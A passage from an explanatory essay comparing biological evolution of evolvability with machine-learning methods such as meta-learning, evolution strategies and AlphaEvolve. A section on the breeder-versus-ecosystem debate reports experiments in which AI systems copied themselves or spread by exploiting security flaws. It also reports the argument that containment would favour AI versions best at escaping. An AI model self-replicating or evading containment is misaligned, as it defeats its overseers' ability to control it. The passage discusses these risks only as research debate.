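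The gene was so useful because of a sequence of seven DNA letters near its start, GGTGCCC. The next four letters are GGTG again. If the two strands of DNA separate during copying and rejoin one repeat out of place, the cell copies the seven letters twice. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and seven is not a multiple of three, so the cell misreads everything after the extra copy and the gene stops working. Deleting the extra copy repairs the gene. So does adding two more, because three extra copies make 21 letters, which is a multiple of three. Mutations could therefore turn the gene off and on repeatedly in this lineage without permanently damaging it.

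Each extra copy also gives the strands more places to slip. The rate of this kind of mutation in the gene was several hundred times the original rate with one extra copy, and more than 10,000 times with five. After the site took over, the share of lineages that went extinct at each switch fell from 26 per cent to 10 per cent.

The way the site arose answers the sceptics' objection, because no step required giving up a present advantage for a future one. Before the lineage that took over appeared, the gene and the DNA just ahead of it had collected 24 mutations, each of which spread because it produced the form that was useful at the time. Some weakened the gene's product and turned the cell into a mat-former. Others turned it back by making the cell read the gene more often. By the end, the cell was reading the gene 30 times as often as its ancestor did, and frequent reading makes DNA more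 likely to slip. Many mutations could switch a cell's form equally well, but some left better options for the next switch, and the extinctions removed the lineages left with worse ones.

In a harsher follow-up, the researchers started 32 lineages from a clone with one extra copy, cut the population size by a factor of 30 and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by deleting the extra copy, and all of these failed the second. The survivors came from lineages that had added copies instead. After ten switches, they had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

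Fast switching also had a benefit that nobody had selected for. When metapopulation B switched out of the mat form by changing the number of repeats, 21 per cent of the switches came with an additional mutation, compared with 6 per cent of switches by other means. Cells that switch early have more time to improve in other ways. In one lineage, two of these additional mutations together raised the fitness of the mat form by about 40 per cent.

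A later review, *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, takes this as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. The result does prove that selection can build evolvability when the survival of whole lineages depends on it, but the researchers imposed that condition. They chose the form each lineage had to reach, declared a lineage extinct if it failed, and replaced it with a copy of a survivor. Without these replacements, all four metapopulations would have died out early. The researchers' rule played the same role as MAML's formula, because it kept whatever could adapt to the next task.

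Barnett and colleagues call their regime "contrived" and think such strict conditions are rare in nature. Their best natural candidate is infection. A pathogen has to keep changing to escape the immune system, and often only a few cells pass from one host to the next. Many disease-causing bacteria also carry similar repeats in genes involved in interacting with their host. This fits the theory well, but it does not show that selection between lineages produced the repeats.

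### Changing environments without a breeder

Digital organisms allow a test in which no experimenter replaces lineages. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) used Avida, a virtual world in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. They alternated two environments, each of which rewarded different logic tasks and penalised the tasks the other rewarded. After about 30,000 generations, they took the most common program from each population and made every possible change of one or two instructions, over three million in all. They then counted how many of these mutants were perfectly suited to the opposite environment.

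| Environment during evolution | Median number of such mutants |
|---|---|
| Never changed (first environment) | 1 |
| Switched about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switched about every 30 generations | 45,803 |
| Changed at random about every 30 generations | 16 |

The programs from the middle regime were at a boundary, where a small change turned a program suited to one environment into one suited to the other. Part of this pattern can arise without selection for evolvability, because a lineage that has recently crossed a boundary is still close to it and has little time to drift away in thirty generations. But recent crossing does not explain all of it, because the pattern developed gradually over many switches and then persisted. Lineages near the boundary also had an advantage at every change of environment, without anyone having to declare the slower lineages extinct.

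In a second experiment, the programs' mutation rates could also evolve. In the constant environment, the rate fell from 1 in 1,000 copied instructions to about 1 in 136,000. Under the middle regime, it stayed close to 1 in 1,000. The researchers then moved all the populations to an environment with 127 new tasks. Descendants from the middle regime evolved to perform a median of 42 tasks, compared with 30 for descendants of the original ancestor. The past environment made no clear difference among populations whose mutation rate had been fixed, until the researchers gave those programs the evolved rates.

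A lineage can become better at adapting again to conditions it has met before, which is a form of memory, or better at producing changes of every kind. Metapopulation B had evolved the first type of evolvability, and metapopulations A and C the second. Only the second helped with new tasks, but it is riskier because a higher mutation rate also produces more harmful mutations.

Crombach and Hogeweg (2008), in *Evolution of Evolvability in Gene Regulatory Networks*, found a similar memory in simulated gene networks that alternated between two targets. The populations came to switch about ten times faster. In 11 of 15 runs, they came to rely on a single gene whose duplication or deletion changed the whole network.

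These simulations make second-order selection look easier than the sceptics thought, but they share conditions that favour it. The organisms are asexual, they cannot sense their surroundings, and the environment keeps returning to the same few states. An animal that could detect these changes and adjust its behaviour would depend less on mutation.

### Objectives that engineers write down

Engineers do not have to wait for lineages to die. DiscoRL, the system with which Oh and colleagues discovered a rule for learning from reward, scores the rule by how well agents do after learning with it. The rule is itself a neural network with adjustable weights η. It reads an agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and produces targets for the agent to move towards. The agent's own weights θ change with every such step. The outer loop then seeks to

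maximise over η: the average reward J(θ) of agents that learn by rule η, across many games

To decide how to change the rule, it multiplies two quantities:

∇J(η) ≈ average of (∂θ/∂η) · ∇J(θ)

DiscoRL uses two quantities to adjust its learning rule: how a small change to the rule would have altered the agent's weights, and how altering those weights would have changed the agent's reward. Natural selection has no counterpart to the first, although DiscoRL calculates only a limited number of updates ahead to keep the computation manageable.

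Evolvability ES, which Gajewski, Clune and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the same directness to evolution itself. It looks for a genome, here the weights θ of a network that controls a simulated robot, whose mutated copies behave as differently from one another as possible:

maximise over θ: Var[B(θ + ε)]

B is a measure of behaviour, such as where the robot ends up, and ε is a random mutation. If mutations have a typical size of 0.1 and behaviour changes by 1 unit per unit of θ, the mutated copies will differ by about 0.1; if it changes by 20 units, they will differ by about 2. The formula therefore pushes the genome towards places where small changes have large effects, like the boundaries in Avida. In the experiments, mutated copies of one controller walked in different directions, so adapting to a new direction took little more than picking the right copy. The method performed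 competitively with MAML.

Evolvability ES rewards varied behaviour, which may be useless, and DiscoRL rewards success only on the games used in its search, so neither formula fully captures evolvability. An explicit objective always covers a particular set of tasks, and how well a system adapts beyond them remains a by-product in both engineering and evolution.

### In-context learning

Language models weaken the contrast from the machine side. In-context learning came out of training whose stated goal was to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss is

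L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A language model's training loss on a text is the total surprisal of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Although the formula has no term for tasks or learning, summing the loss over the whole text rewards a model for adapting while it reads, much as MAML++ does, whether or not anyone intended this. For example, if a text lists twenty words of an invented code with their translations, one per line, a model that works out the code by the fifth line will predict the other fifteen translations better.

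Training does not always produce the ability, because a model can lower its loss by memorising. If the same code appears in thousands of texts, the model can store it in its weights and make no use of the examples. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that small models learned from context when the training data contained many rare items that came in bursts. Ordinary language has this pattern. Most texts never mention a given surname, but a text that mentions it once often mentions it again.

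Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain the choice between the two strategies in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In simplified form, suppose that memorising D tasks makes the model more complex by an amount C(D) and lowers its loss by g(D) on each training example. Memorising then pays off after N examples, where

N = C(D) / g(D)

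More tasks make memorising more complex. They also make it less useful, since a long list of particular tasks starts to resemble the general case. If going from 10 tasks to 100 made C ten times as large and cut g in half, a model would keep its general strategy for 20 times as long. In the experiments, the time before models switched from generalising to memorising grew more than proportionally with the variety of tasks.

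In-context learning can also disappear. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) reports that small models, after long training, replaced it with a hybrid strategy that relied mostly on memorised answers and used the context to narrow them down. The two strategies shared parts of the network, and in-context learning could appear quickly only because the hybrid was slowly developing at the same time. The paper also identifies training conditions under which in-context learning lasted.

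In-context learning resembles the biological results more than MAML does. Variety in the training data sustains it much as changing goals sustained the adaptability of Parter's circuits, and both abilities can fade when a fixed solution is enough. Large models train on far more varied text than these small ones, so their in-context learning may never fade.

In-context learning also soon stopped being just a by-product. After OpenAI showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples, tests of this ability became a standard way to compare models, and developers could keep the data and designs that did well. Clune and colleagues proposed that modularity likewise first appears as a side effect and that selection then strengthens it.

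### What survives, and who chooses

Developers and natural selection do not keep the same kinds of thing.

| Unit | How it continues | What decides whether it does |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | As copies in offspring, although every body dies | How well their carriers reproduce |
| Organisms | Only through their offspring | Their own survival and reproduction |
| Lineages | By replacing lineages that die out | Whether their members can keep up with change |
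| Model weights | Training adjusts one set of numbers, which developers then copy | Training loss, then developers' tests |
| Agent code | As versions in an archive | Test scores, under rules that people wrote |
| Training recipes | Developers reuse them on new models that start from random weights | How earlier models turned out |

Training recipes are the closest counterpart to a lineage's way of producing variation. A developer can discard a model but keep its recipe because the recipe tends to produce models that learn well. In nature, such selection requires lineages to compete over many generations, but a developer can compare two recipes by testing one finished model from each.

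People might not always do the selecting. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. In the paper, Müller and colleagues argue that some current methods are moving towards ecosystem scenarios, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example.

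Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that the machine's agents are bred, because its designers chose the coding benchmarks that determine which agents produce offspring. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich had already made the general case in *The Selfish Machine*, comparing AI development to the domestication of animals. They concede there that AI systems that reproduced without supervision could become a grave danger.

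Müller and colleagues object that control over AI is too scattered for the comparison with selective breeding. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced dog breeds by following their own preferences, and he thinks similarly varied preferences make it less likely that AI systems will all evolve in one dangerous direction. Criminals who favour models that evade filters are also selecting for a human purpose, though a harmful one.

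In their reply, Müller and colleagues also object that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that farmers bred animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

Boudry has the stronger argument about who sets the selection criteria today. But a breeder's criteria do not determine everything that breeding produces. Clune's simulation selected for correct answers and short connections, and it produced networks that also adapted quickly. When developers selected language models for predicting text, the models also became able to learn from examples. Both surprises were welcome, but the process does not guarantee that unexpected traits will be. Müller and colleagues' concern about hidden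 traits therefore holds even if every AI system is as domesticated as Boudry says.

The two sides largely agree about what would happen outside human control. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to contain an evolving AI would favour the versions best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, but expects a long contest with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Barnett's experiment suggests that defenders would favour versions that were good at changing, as well as versions that were good at hiding, if they kept changing their methods and surviving copies kept replacing those removed. These conditions would repeat the regime that produced metapopulation B.

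Researchers disagree about how close any present system comes to this. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or spread by exploiting security flaws, but acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve. Second-order selection also requires copies that differ in heritable ways and compete for many rounds. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to turn the distinction between breeders and ecosystems into measurable thresholds. They also want regulators to assess the whole system around a model, because a model that cannot change its own weights may still run inside software that copies, alters and selects its agents.

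## How new variants are produced

Selection can only keep or discard variants that something else has produced. In living things, mutation and development together produce these variants. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help the organism, even at sites that mutate unusually often, such as the repeats in metapopulation B.

A neural network's gradient gives a direction in which to move every parameter at once, and calculating it takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. A language model that edits code instead proposes changes based on the code it was trained on, and often also on a record of how earlier versions failed.

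### One direction among a million

The weakness of random mutation in the hundred-gene network follows from a general fact about spaces with many dimensions. Take a random step v and the direction of fastest improvement g, both of length 1. For a small step, the improvement is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the step points exactly the right way and 0 if it points sideways. The squares of v's N components add up to 1, and no direction is special, so the squared component along g averages 1/N. The typical cosine is therefore

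|cos(v, g)| ≈ 1/√N

With a million parameters, the typical cosine is 0.001. If development confines variation to 100 useful dimensions, this rises to 1/√100, or 0.1, even though mutations are still blind.

This calculation assumes that steps are small enough for the landscape to be roughly a uniform slope, that all permitted directions are equally likely, and, most importantly, that the best direction lies within the 100 dimensions.

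| How the step is chosen | Typical cosine with the best direction |
|---|---|
| Along the gradient | 1 |
| At random among 1,000,000 dimensions | 0.001 |
| At random among 100 dimensions that contain the best direction | 0.1 |
| At random among 100 dimensions picked without regard to the task | 0.001 |
| At random among 100 dimensions at right angles to the best direction | 0 |

The fourth row shows that restricting variation to fewer dimensions does not help by itself. A set of 100 dimensions chosen at random captures only √(100/1,000,000), or 0.01, of the best direction, and a random step within it captures a tenth of that, or 0.001. The restriction helps only if some process has matched those dimensions to the task. In a lineage, that process would mostly be past selection.

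Developmental bias and gradients both address the problem that almost all directions of change are useless. Gradient descent computes a new direction from the current loss at every step, whereas a lineage inherits its bias from its past. The inherited bias takes no extra work to use, but it may be out of date.

### Evolution along the lines that development favours

Biologists have looked for this effect by comparing how lineages diverged with the variation available to them. A population's line of least resistance is the direction in which it has the most heritable variation, which is the longest axis of the G matrix in the breeder's equation. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* (Stansfield and Parsons, 2024) reviews studies that found evolution following such lines. Threespine sticklebacks, small fish that have repeatedly colonised lakes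 from the sea, diverged along theirs more closely than chance would predict for at least four million years. Rodents followed theirs for 6.5 million years before departing from it. In one study, evolution was three to four times slower when selection favoured a different direction.

That effect is much smaller than the hundredfold difference in the worked example. One likely reason is that biologists compare a modest number of body measurements, which development has already filtered, rather than the millions of positions where a genome can mutate.

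Exceptions include lineages that did not evolve along their genetic lines of least resistance and a study that found a different G matrix in every generation. However, a meta-analysis found that several features of the matrix, especially the direction of its longest axis, were broadly similar in 74 per cent of studies that compared populations, species, sexes or experimental treatments.

A harder problem is telling cause from effect. If selection shapes development, as Rohner and Berger suspect it did in fly wings, a lineage's evolution may match its line of least resistance because the same history of selection shaped both. Comparisons between species cannot easily distinguish this from development steering evolution. The butterfly experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled selection, and colour still hardly responded when they selected two spots in opposite directions.

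Stansfield and Parsons describe two other cases. In mammals, signals that promote and inhibit growth keep molar sizes in a consistent ratio, so development rules out some combinations of sizes before selection can act on them. Marine sticklebacks, which represent the ancestors of the lake fish, can develop feeding structures like those of either bottom-feeding or open-water lake fish, depending on their surroundings. Development could apparently produce these forms before the lake populations diverged, which supports the view that it helped direct their divergence.

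### Random steps in large language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports fine-tuning networks with billions of parameters using only 30 random variants at a time, although by the 1/√N rule random changes should be hopeless in networks that large. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) investigates how this is possible. In each round, the method makes 30 variants by adding random noise to all the weights, then scores each variant. It then moves the original weights by a weighted average of the 30 noise patterns, towards those whose variants scored above average and away from those whose variants scored below.

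In a model with 7 billion parameters, a random step typically has a cosine of 0.000012 with the useful direction. Averaging 30 such steps raises this by a factor of √30, to about 0.000065, so the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. The model still improved steadily at small Sudoku puzzles and an arithmetic game.

For much of training, all 30 variants performed worse than the model they came from. Dailey and colleagues explain that the variants all lie at almost the same distance from the original and so suffer about the same damage. The differences between their scores still indicate which ones moved partly in a useful direction. Smaller changes produced more variants that beat the original, but training went more slowly because noise obscured the differences. Natural selection could not use such differences among mutants that were all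 worse than their parent, since it would remove them all.

The method also depends on most of those 15,000 units doing no harm. Gan and Isola (2026) found in *Neural Thickets* that random changes to a large trained model often improve it. They made 5,000 random variants of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a task and had them vote on each answer. This was competitive with standard training methods that used the same amount of computation. Larger models had a higher share of variants that improved on the original, while random changes to untrained networks achieved almost nothing.

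One explanation is that only a few directions matter for any given task, so a random step often has a reasonable component along them. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that helpful variation comes from diverse training. Small networks trained to continue many kinds of curve had varied and useful neighbours, while networks trained only on straight lines had neighbours that behaved much alike. Gan and Isola conclude that ordinary pretraining finds a starting point like MAML's, even though it doesn't explicitly optimise for one. This is the closest counterpart in machine learning to developmental bias, because the changes are random but past training has shaped their effects.

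The gains were partly superficial. On a test of school mathematics, 19.0 percentage points came from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems the original model had got wrong. Variants that improved most at one task also tended to get worse at others. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 variants per model and, on the same mathematics test, found improved variants of 12 of the 18 models. It found no improved variants of any model for the three behaviours that only a narrow range of weights could produce.

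### Do trained networks have an evolvable map?

In these comparisons, a network's weights correspond to genes and its behaviour to the body. Katona, Franks and Walker (2021), in *Quality Evolvability ES*, distinguish two ways such a system could become more evolvable. It could improve a developmental program that turns genes into traits, or it could move to a genome whose neighbours happen to be good. When evolution acts directly on the weights, there is no developmental program, so only the second is possible.

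*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that ordinary training finds a poor neighbourhood. It compares two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing parents from a set of 15, while an algorithm mutated the networks that drew them. The second learned by gradient descent to copy the first one's picture almost perfectly.

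Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight produced meaningless distortions. The bred network used largely the same internal parts for both sides of the face, whereas the trained network built the sides separately and became symmetrical only in its final layer. They call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should vary separately affect one another.

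Researchers attribute the difference largely to the order of learning. Symmetry appeared among the bred skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull, so later features could build on it. The evolutionary algorithm alone does not explain the result, because it produced bloated networks when researchers gave it Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The result seems to depend on open-ended search, in which people follow whatever looks interesting instead of aiming at a particular picture. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models that can judge images. Changing the weights of the network behind one resulting skull altered the image fairly smoothly, but no weight neatly controlled a feature such as the mouth.

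Other work suggests that gradient descent can do better. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network but trained its weights from scratch, and obtained partly symmetrical internal features. They had similar success when they started with a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others. Both the choice of connections and the number of layers had to be right. Three standard methods of cutting the network to the same size produced no weights that could be changed without spoiling the picture.

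In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective but not the wiring. They trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and penalised the first when its activity was hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular internal patterns. The same penalty helped a small language-model-style network learn the general rule for division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. It took about a twelfth as many training steps as with a standard penalty alone. Open-ended search may therefore be unnecessary, although both problems have far simpler regularities than ordinary language does.

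In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether the internal organisation matters in practice. They trained skull networks further on a small part of the picture, so that the mouth opened and then closed again, and repeated this 30 times. The rest of the face stayed intact in the bred network and gradually decayed in the trained one. But when they trained the networks to draw an X across one side of the face, both kinds forgot badly. The bred network's advantage was thus limited to changes that suited its organisation, as with the linked limbs.

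Gan and Isola's language models, also trained by gradient descent, look much more evolvable than the trained skull network. A plausible reason is that the skull network learned a single picture, while a language model learns from an enormous range of text. Kumar and colleagues suggest that many examples might push a network towards a unified representation, but they also warn that more data could hide the fractures. GPT-3 could add up pencils and erasers but failed with chickens and geese. GPT-4 handled both, though its success does not show whether it uses one method or several.

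### Borrowing from development

A human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold some 6 billion bits. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections among 86 billion neurons, and specifying where each connection leads would take about 36 bits. The full list would need some 600,000 times more bits than the genome can hold, so genes can specify only rules for wiring a brain. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck and argued that it may be useful because it favours rules that apply widely.

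Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with a small network that generated the weights of a larger one. They compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and before any further training, the resulting networks performed almost as well as fully trained ones. Compression also helped the networks learn new tasks, but only when the original problem was complex.

The other experiments give mixed support to the idea that tight limits help. In its favor, the bred networks forgot more as Lehman and Stanley gave them more spare neurons. But in Do and colleagues' experiments, small size alone was not enough, and Gan and Isola found the most useful variation around the largest models. However, a genome corresponds to a small set of rules for building a large network, not to a small network.

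Quality Evolvability ES, by Katona and colleagues, builds on Evolvability ES, which rewards only variety among offspring. The newer method scores offspring on how well they perform and how much their behaviour differs. It ranks one offspring above another if the first is at least as good on both measures and better on one, then moves the parent towards the higher-ranked offspring. In simulated walking tasks, robots learned faster this way than when the algorithm selected for performance alone. The method could also handle deceptive tasks, where the changes that help at first lead to a dead end.

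The result depends on how the researchers measure behaviour. If they measure a robot's final position and its maze is open on one side, the robot can score well by wandering outside without learning to navigate. The pressure for variety also stays constant, so Katona and colleagues expect the method to get stuck in a dead end that is large enough to allow varied behaviour.

Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, want to rebuild AI more thoroughly. They compare machine learning to the Modern Synthesis, the dominant theory in twentieth-century biology, which explained inheritance and selection but not how organisms develop. They argue that neural networks likewise adjust many unstructured weights, and that this is why they lose old knowledge when they learn new tasks and why people cannot understand how they work.

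A companion paper, *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden, 2025), describes gradient descent as selection from a single pool of variation, the random weights a network starts with. Training strengthens the useful ones, but nothing creates new variation that builds on what the network has learned. Animals routinely produce such variation. The developing brain grows too many connections and prunes the weaker ones. In a growing limb, other tissues form around the bone in response to its signals, so a change in the skeleton does not require matching mutations in those tissues. Erden and Faltings present two learning systems based on such principles.

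Erden's claim that new variation cannot enter a trained network without disrupting what it already knows is too sweeping. Dailey and colleagues made very large random changes to a large model while it improved. The networks that Lehman and Stanley bred also kept most of their knowledge under ordinary gradient descent, so forgetting depends partly on how a network has organised what it knows. However, Gan and Isola's variants often got better at one skill but worse at others, which is the kind of interference that Erden and Faltings want to remove.

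### Language models as the source of variation

Gradients are of little help with program code because changing one character usually breaks a program, leaving no smooth slope to follow. Friedberg faced this problem. A language model avoids it by proposing mostly code that runs, much as biological development tends to produce viable bodies despite mutations.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced, is a prominent example. It keeps a database of programs and repeats the following steps:

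1. It selects earlier programs from the database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Two versions of Google's Gemini model propose changes. A fast one supplies many ideas, and a more powerful one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. Automated evaluators run the new programs and score them.
4. The scored programs go into the database, where an evolutionary algorithm determines which ones will appear in later prompts.

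*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's language model as mutating the better programs and its evaluator as the fitness function. But the mutations are far from random. The search that found a faster way to multiply matrices needed only 15 mutations, even though they changed the program's optimiser, loss function and starting weights. The resulting method multiplies four-by-four complex matrices using 48 scalar multiplications, improving on an algorithm from 1969. Across more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent.

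It has also improved the hardware and software on which AI runs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) added to the first year's results.

| Reported | What AlphaEvolve improved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Scheduling in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity |
| 2025 | Matrix multiplication in Gemini's training | 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1% |
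| 2025 | FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use | Up to 32.5% faster |
| 2025 | A circuit in Google's AI chips | Removed unnecessary bits |
| 2026 | Rules for what to keep in fast memory | Two days' work in place of months |
| 2026 | Google's Spanner database | 20% less excess writing of data |
| 2026 | A large model at the payments company Klarna | Training speed doubled |

In the second row, a large gain in one routine produced only a small gain overall. Making the routine 23 per cent faster saves about 19 per cent of its running time, so a total saving of 1 per cent implies that the routine took up only about a twentieth of training time. By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips, and according to Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, the system became generally available to cloud customers that July.

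Final scores do not show what kind of variation produced them. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs, each with 100 rounds of proposals, from four similar systems. The line of descent from the starting program to the best one was typically four to six edits long, so most of the effort went into branches that did not produce the best program.

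The language models were also biased towards adjusting numerical settings. This was their most common edit, but new program structures, efficiency improvements and the use of outside code libraries were more likely to raise the score. Around 30 per cent of the lines they added were exact copies of lines the search had previously deleted. Biological mutations can also undo earlier mutations, and a lineage has no record of what has failed. These systems do store their earlier programs, so engineers could have them check each proposal against that record before testing it.

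## How long each loop takes and how much it learns

Even a search that proposes good variants is slow if each test takes a generation. "Timescale" here can mean how much clock time a step takes, how many inner steps fit into one outer step, or how much information an outer step adds. A loop can be fast by one measure and slow by another.

In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) describe a small meta-learning experiment. They trained a learned optimiser, a small neural network that replaces the fixed formula for adjusting a model's weights during training. The outer loop revised the optimiser 100,000 times, once after every 50 steps of training on tiny images, and took 4.5 hours on one chip.

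| Learner | Clock time per outer step | Inner steps per outer step | Information per outer step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, in a contest between two lineages | At least 12 days | 883 generations | At most 1 bit, if the lineages start out equally common |
| Long-lived animal, over one generation | 25 years | 1.26 billion brain updates, by Pope's count | 1 bit or thousands, depending on the theory |
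| Celo2 | 0.16 seconds | 50 gradient steps | Not measured |
| Frontier model in 2026 (assumed figures) | 90 days | 1 million gradient steps | Not measured |

The bacterial row uses the length of Woods and colleagues' replays and assumes a division every 20 minutes. A generation is an inner step in that row, which follows the lineage comparison, but an outer step in the animal row, which follows the lifetime comparison. The last row is only an illustration, because developers of frontier models seldom publish such figures. It assumes that people revise the training recipe between runs. An outer loop that rewrites only the code around the model can be much quicker. For example, AIDE² tried a new rewrite about every two hours.

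### How much a population can learn in one generation

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay used a simple model to study this question. Worden (2022) describes the model in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* to criticise it. A genome is a list of G positions, each either good (1) or bad (0), and fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies.

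Without recombination, the population gains at most about one bit of information per generation. Each genome survives or dies as a whole, so killing half the population gives one yes-or-no result per genome. Two good mutations in different lineages have to compete, even if they would work well together.

Recombination lets offspring combine them. Suppose the genomes start out random. The average fitness is then G/2, and the standard deviation is √G/2. Keeping the better half of a bell curve raises its average by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the gain is

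0.8 × √G/2 = 0.4√G

With a million positions, that is 400 more good ones in one generation. Mating then shuffles the survivors' genes and restores much of the spread, so selection can make another gain of similar size in the next generation. MacKay concluded that a sexual population can gain on the order of √G bits per generation.

The result depends on the assumptions that every position has a small effect, that the effects add up, and that the population already contains plenty of good variants. Worden considers the additive assumption absurd because a cell often needs a whole chain of enzymes, and if one fails, the others are of no use. He also objects that only an observer who already knows which positions are good could count MacKay's bits.

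Worden measures information in an organism's traits instead. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown. He calculates that a species can gain at most about log₂(n/2) bits per generation in the long run, with or without sex, where n is the number of offspring per pair. Four offspring per pair allow one bit, and sixteen allow three. This limit covers all of a species' traits combined, so he expects the brain's design to gain less than one bit per generation. At 25 years per generation, that is at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, over the two million years in which the human brain expanded. MacKay's limit would allow thousands of times more over the same period.

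Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derive a more general limit. They define information by how far selection shifts the likely outcomes of evolution away from what mutation and chance alone would produce. Its increase in one generation is at most

k × N × C

where N is the population size, k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction, and C measures how much fitness varies. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half reproduces equally, C is 1, so a sexual population of 1,000 could gain up to 2,000 bits.

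A population gets close to this limit only when selection on each position is weak. Chance already moves gene frequencies up and down, so a slight push in one direction adds little to C. Strong selection can yield as little as one bit per unit of C, which is why earlier calculations that ignored chance gave such strict limits. In one of their simulations, weak selection maintained 88 bits across 1,000 positions in a population of only 40.

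In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky had also argued for a strict limit on how much genetic information a species can maintain. An addendum to the post reports that simulations of a sexual population did not match this limit. In one simulation, the amount of information maintained rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the amount. Worden's doubts about additive fitness are reasonable, but his limit looks too strict as a general law. But the newer limit is only a ceiling, and real populations may stay well below it.

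The answer also depends on how information is defined. In the first generation of MacKay's model, the chance that a given position is good rises from 0.5 to 0.5004, which adds 400 good positions across the genome. By Hledík and colleagues' measure, this gain amounts to only about half a bit. Once three quarters of the positions are good, another 300 add about 475 bits by the same measure. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes another measure, based on describing an organism with a code suited to its fitness landscape.

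Bits per generation therefore shouldn't be compared directly with a count of gradient steps, because a bit measures a result and a step is a unit of work from which a network may learn a great deal or nothing. A gradient contains a number for every weight, but much of it may be noise or repeat what earlier steps contributed. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to measure how much the networks that training is likely to produce differ from those that random changes would produce. Pope's count of brain updates has the same weakness, since an update is also a unit of work.

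### Judging results too soon

An outer loop that selects on early results tends to favour quick gains over a lasting ability to adapt. This short-horizon bias affects both evolution and machine meta-learning.

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, showed that selection can drive mutation rates too low for long-term adaptation. They used Avida, a virtual world of self-copying programs, and first evolved populations for about 15,000 generations at 15 fixed mutation rates. The best rate for long-term adaptation was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. They then let the rate itself evolve, starting some populations above this optimum and others below it. Both groups ended far below it, even though those that started above it passed through the best rate on the way down.

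As a result, the evolved populations' fitness ended up about ten and thirteen orders of magnitude below that of populations kept at the best rate. Differences can become this large because fitness in Avida doubles with each new task a program learns.

Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and the harm is immediate, while the benefits of a high mutation rate take time. Before generation 50, the lowest rate gave the highest fitness, and the rate that was best in the long term didn't overtake it until around generation 230. When Clune and colleagues put programs with the optimal rate in competition with otherwise identical programs that never mutated, and so could no longer adapt, the programs that never mutated drove the others extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs.

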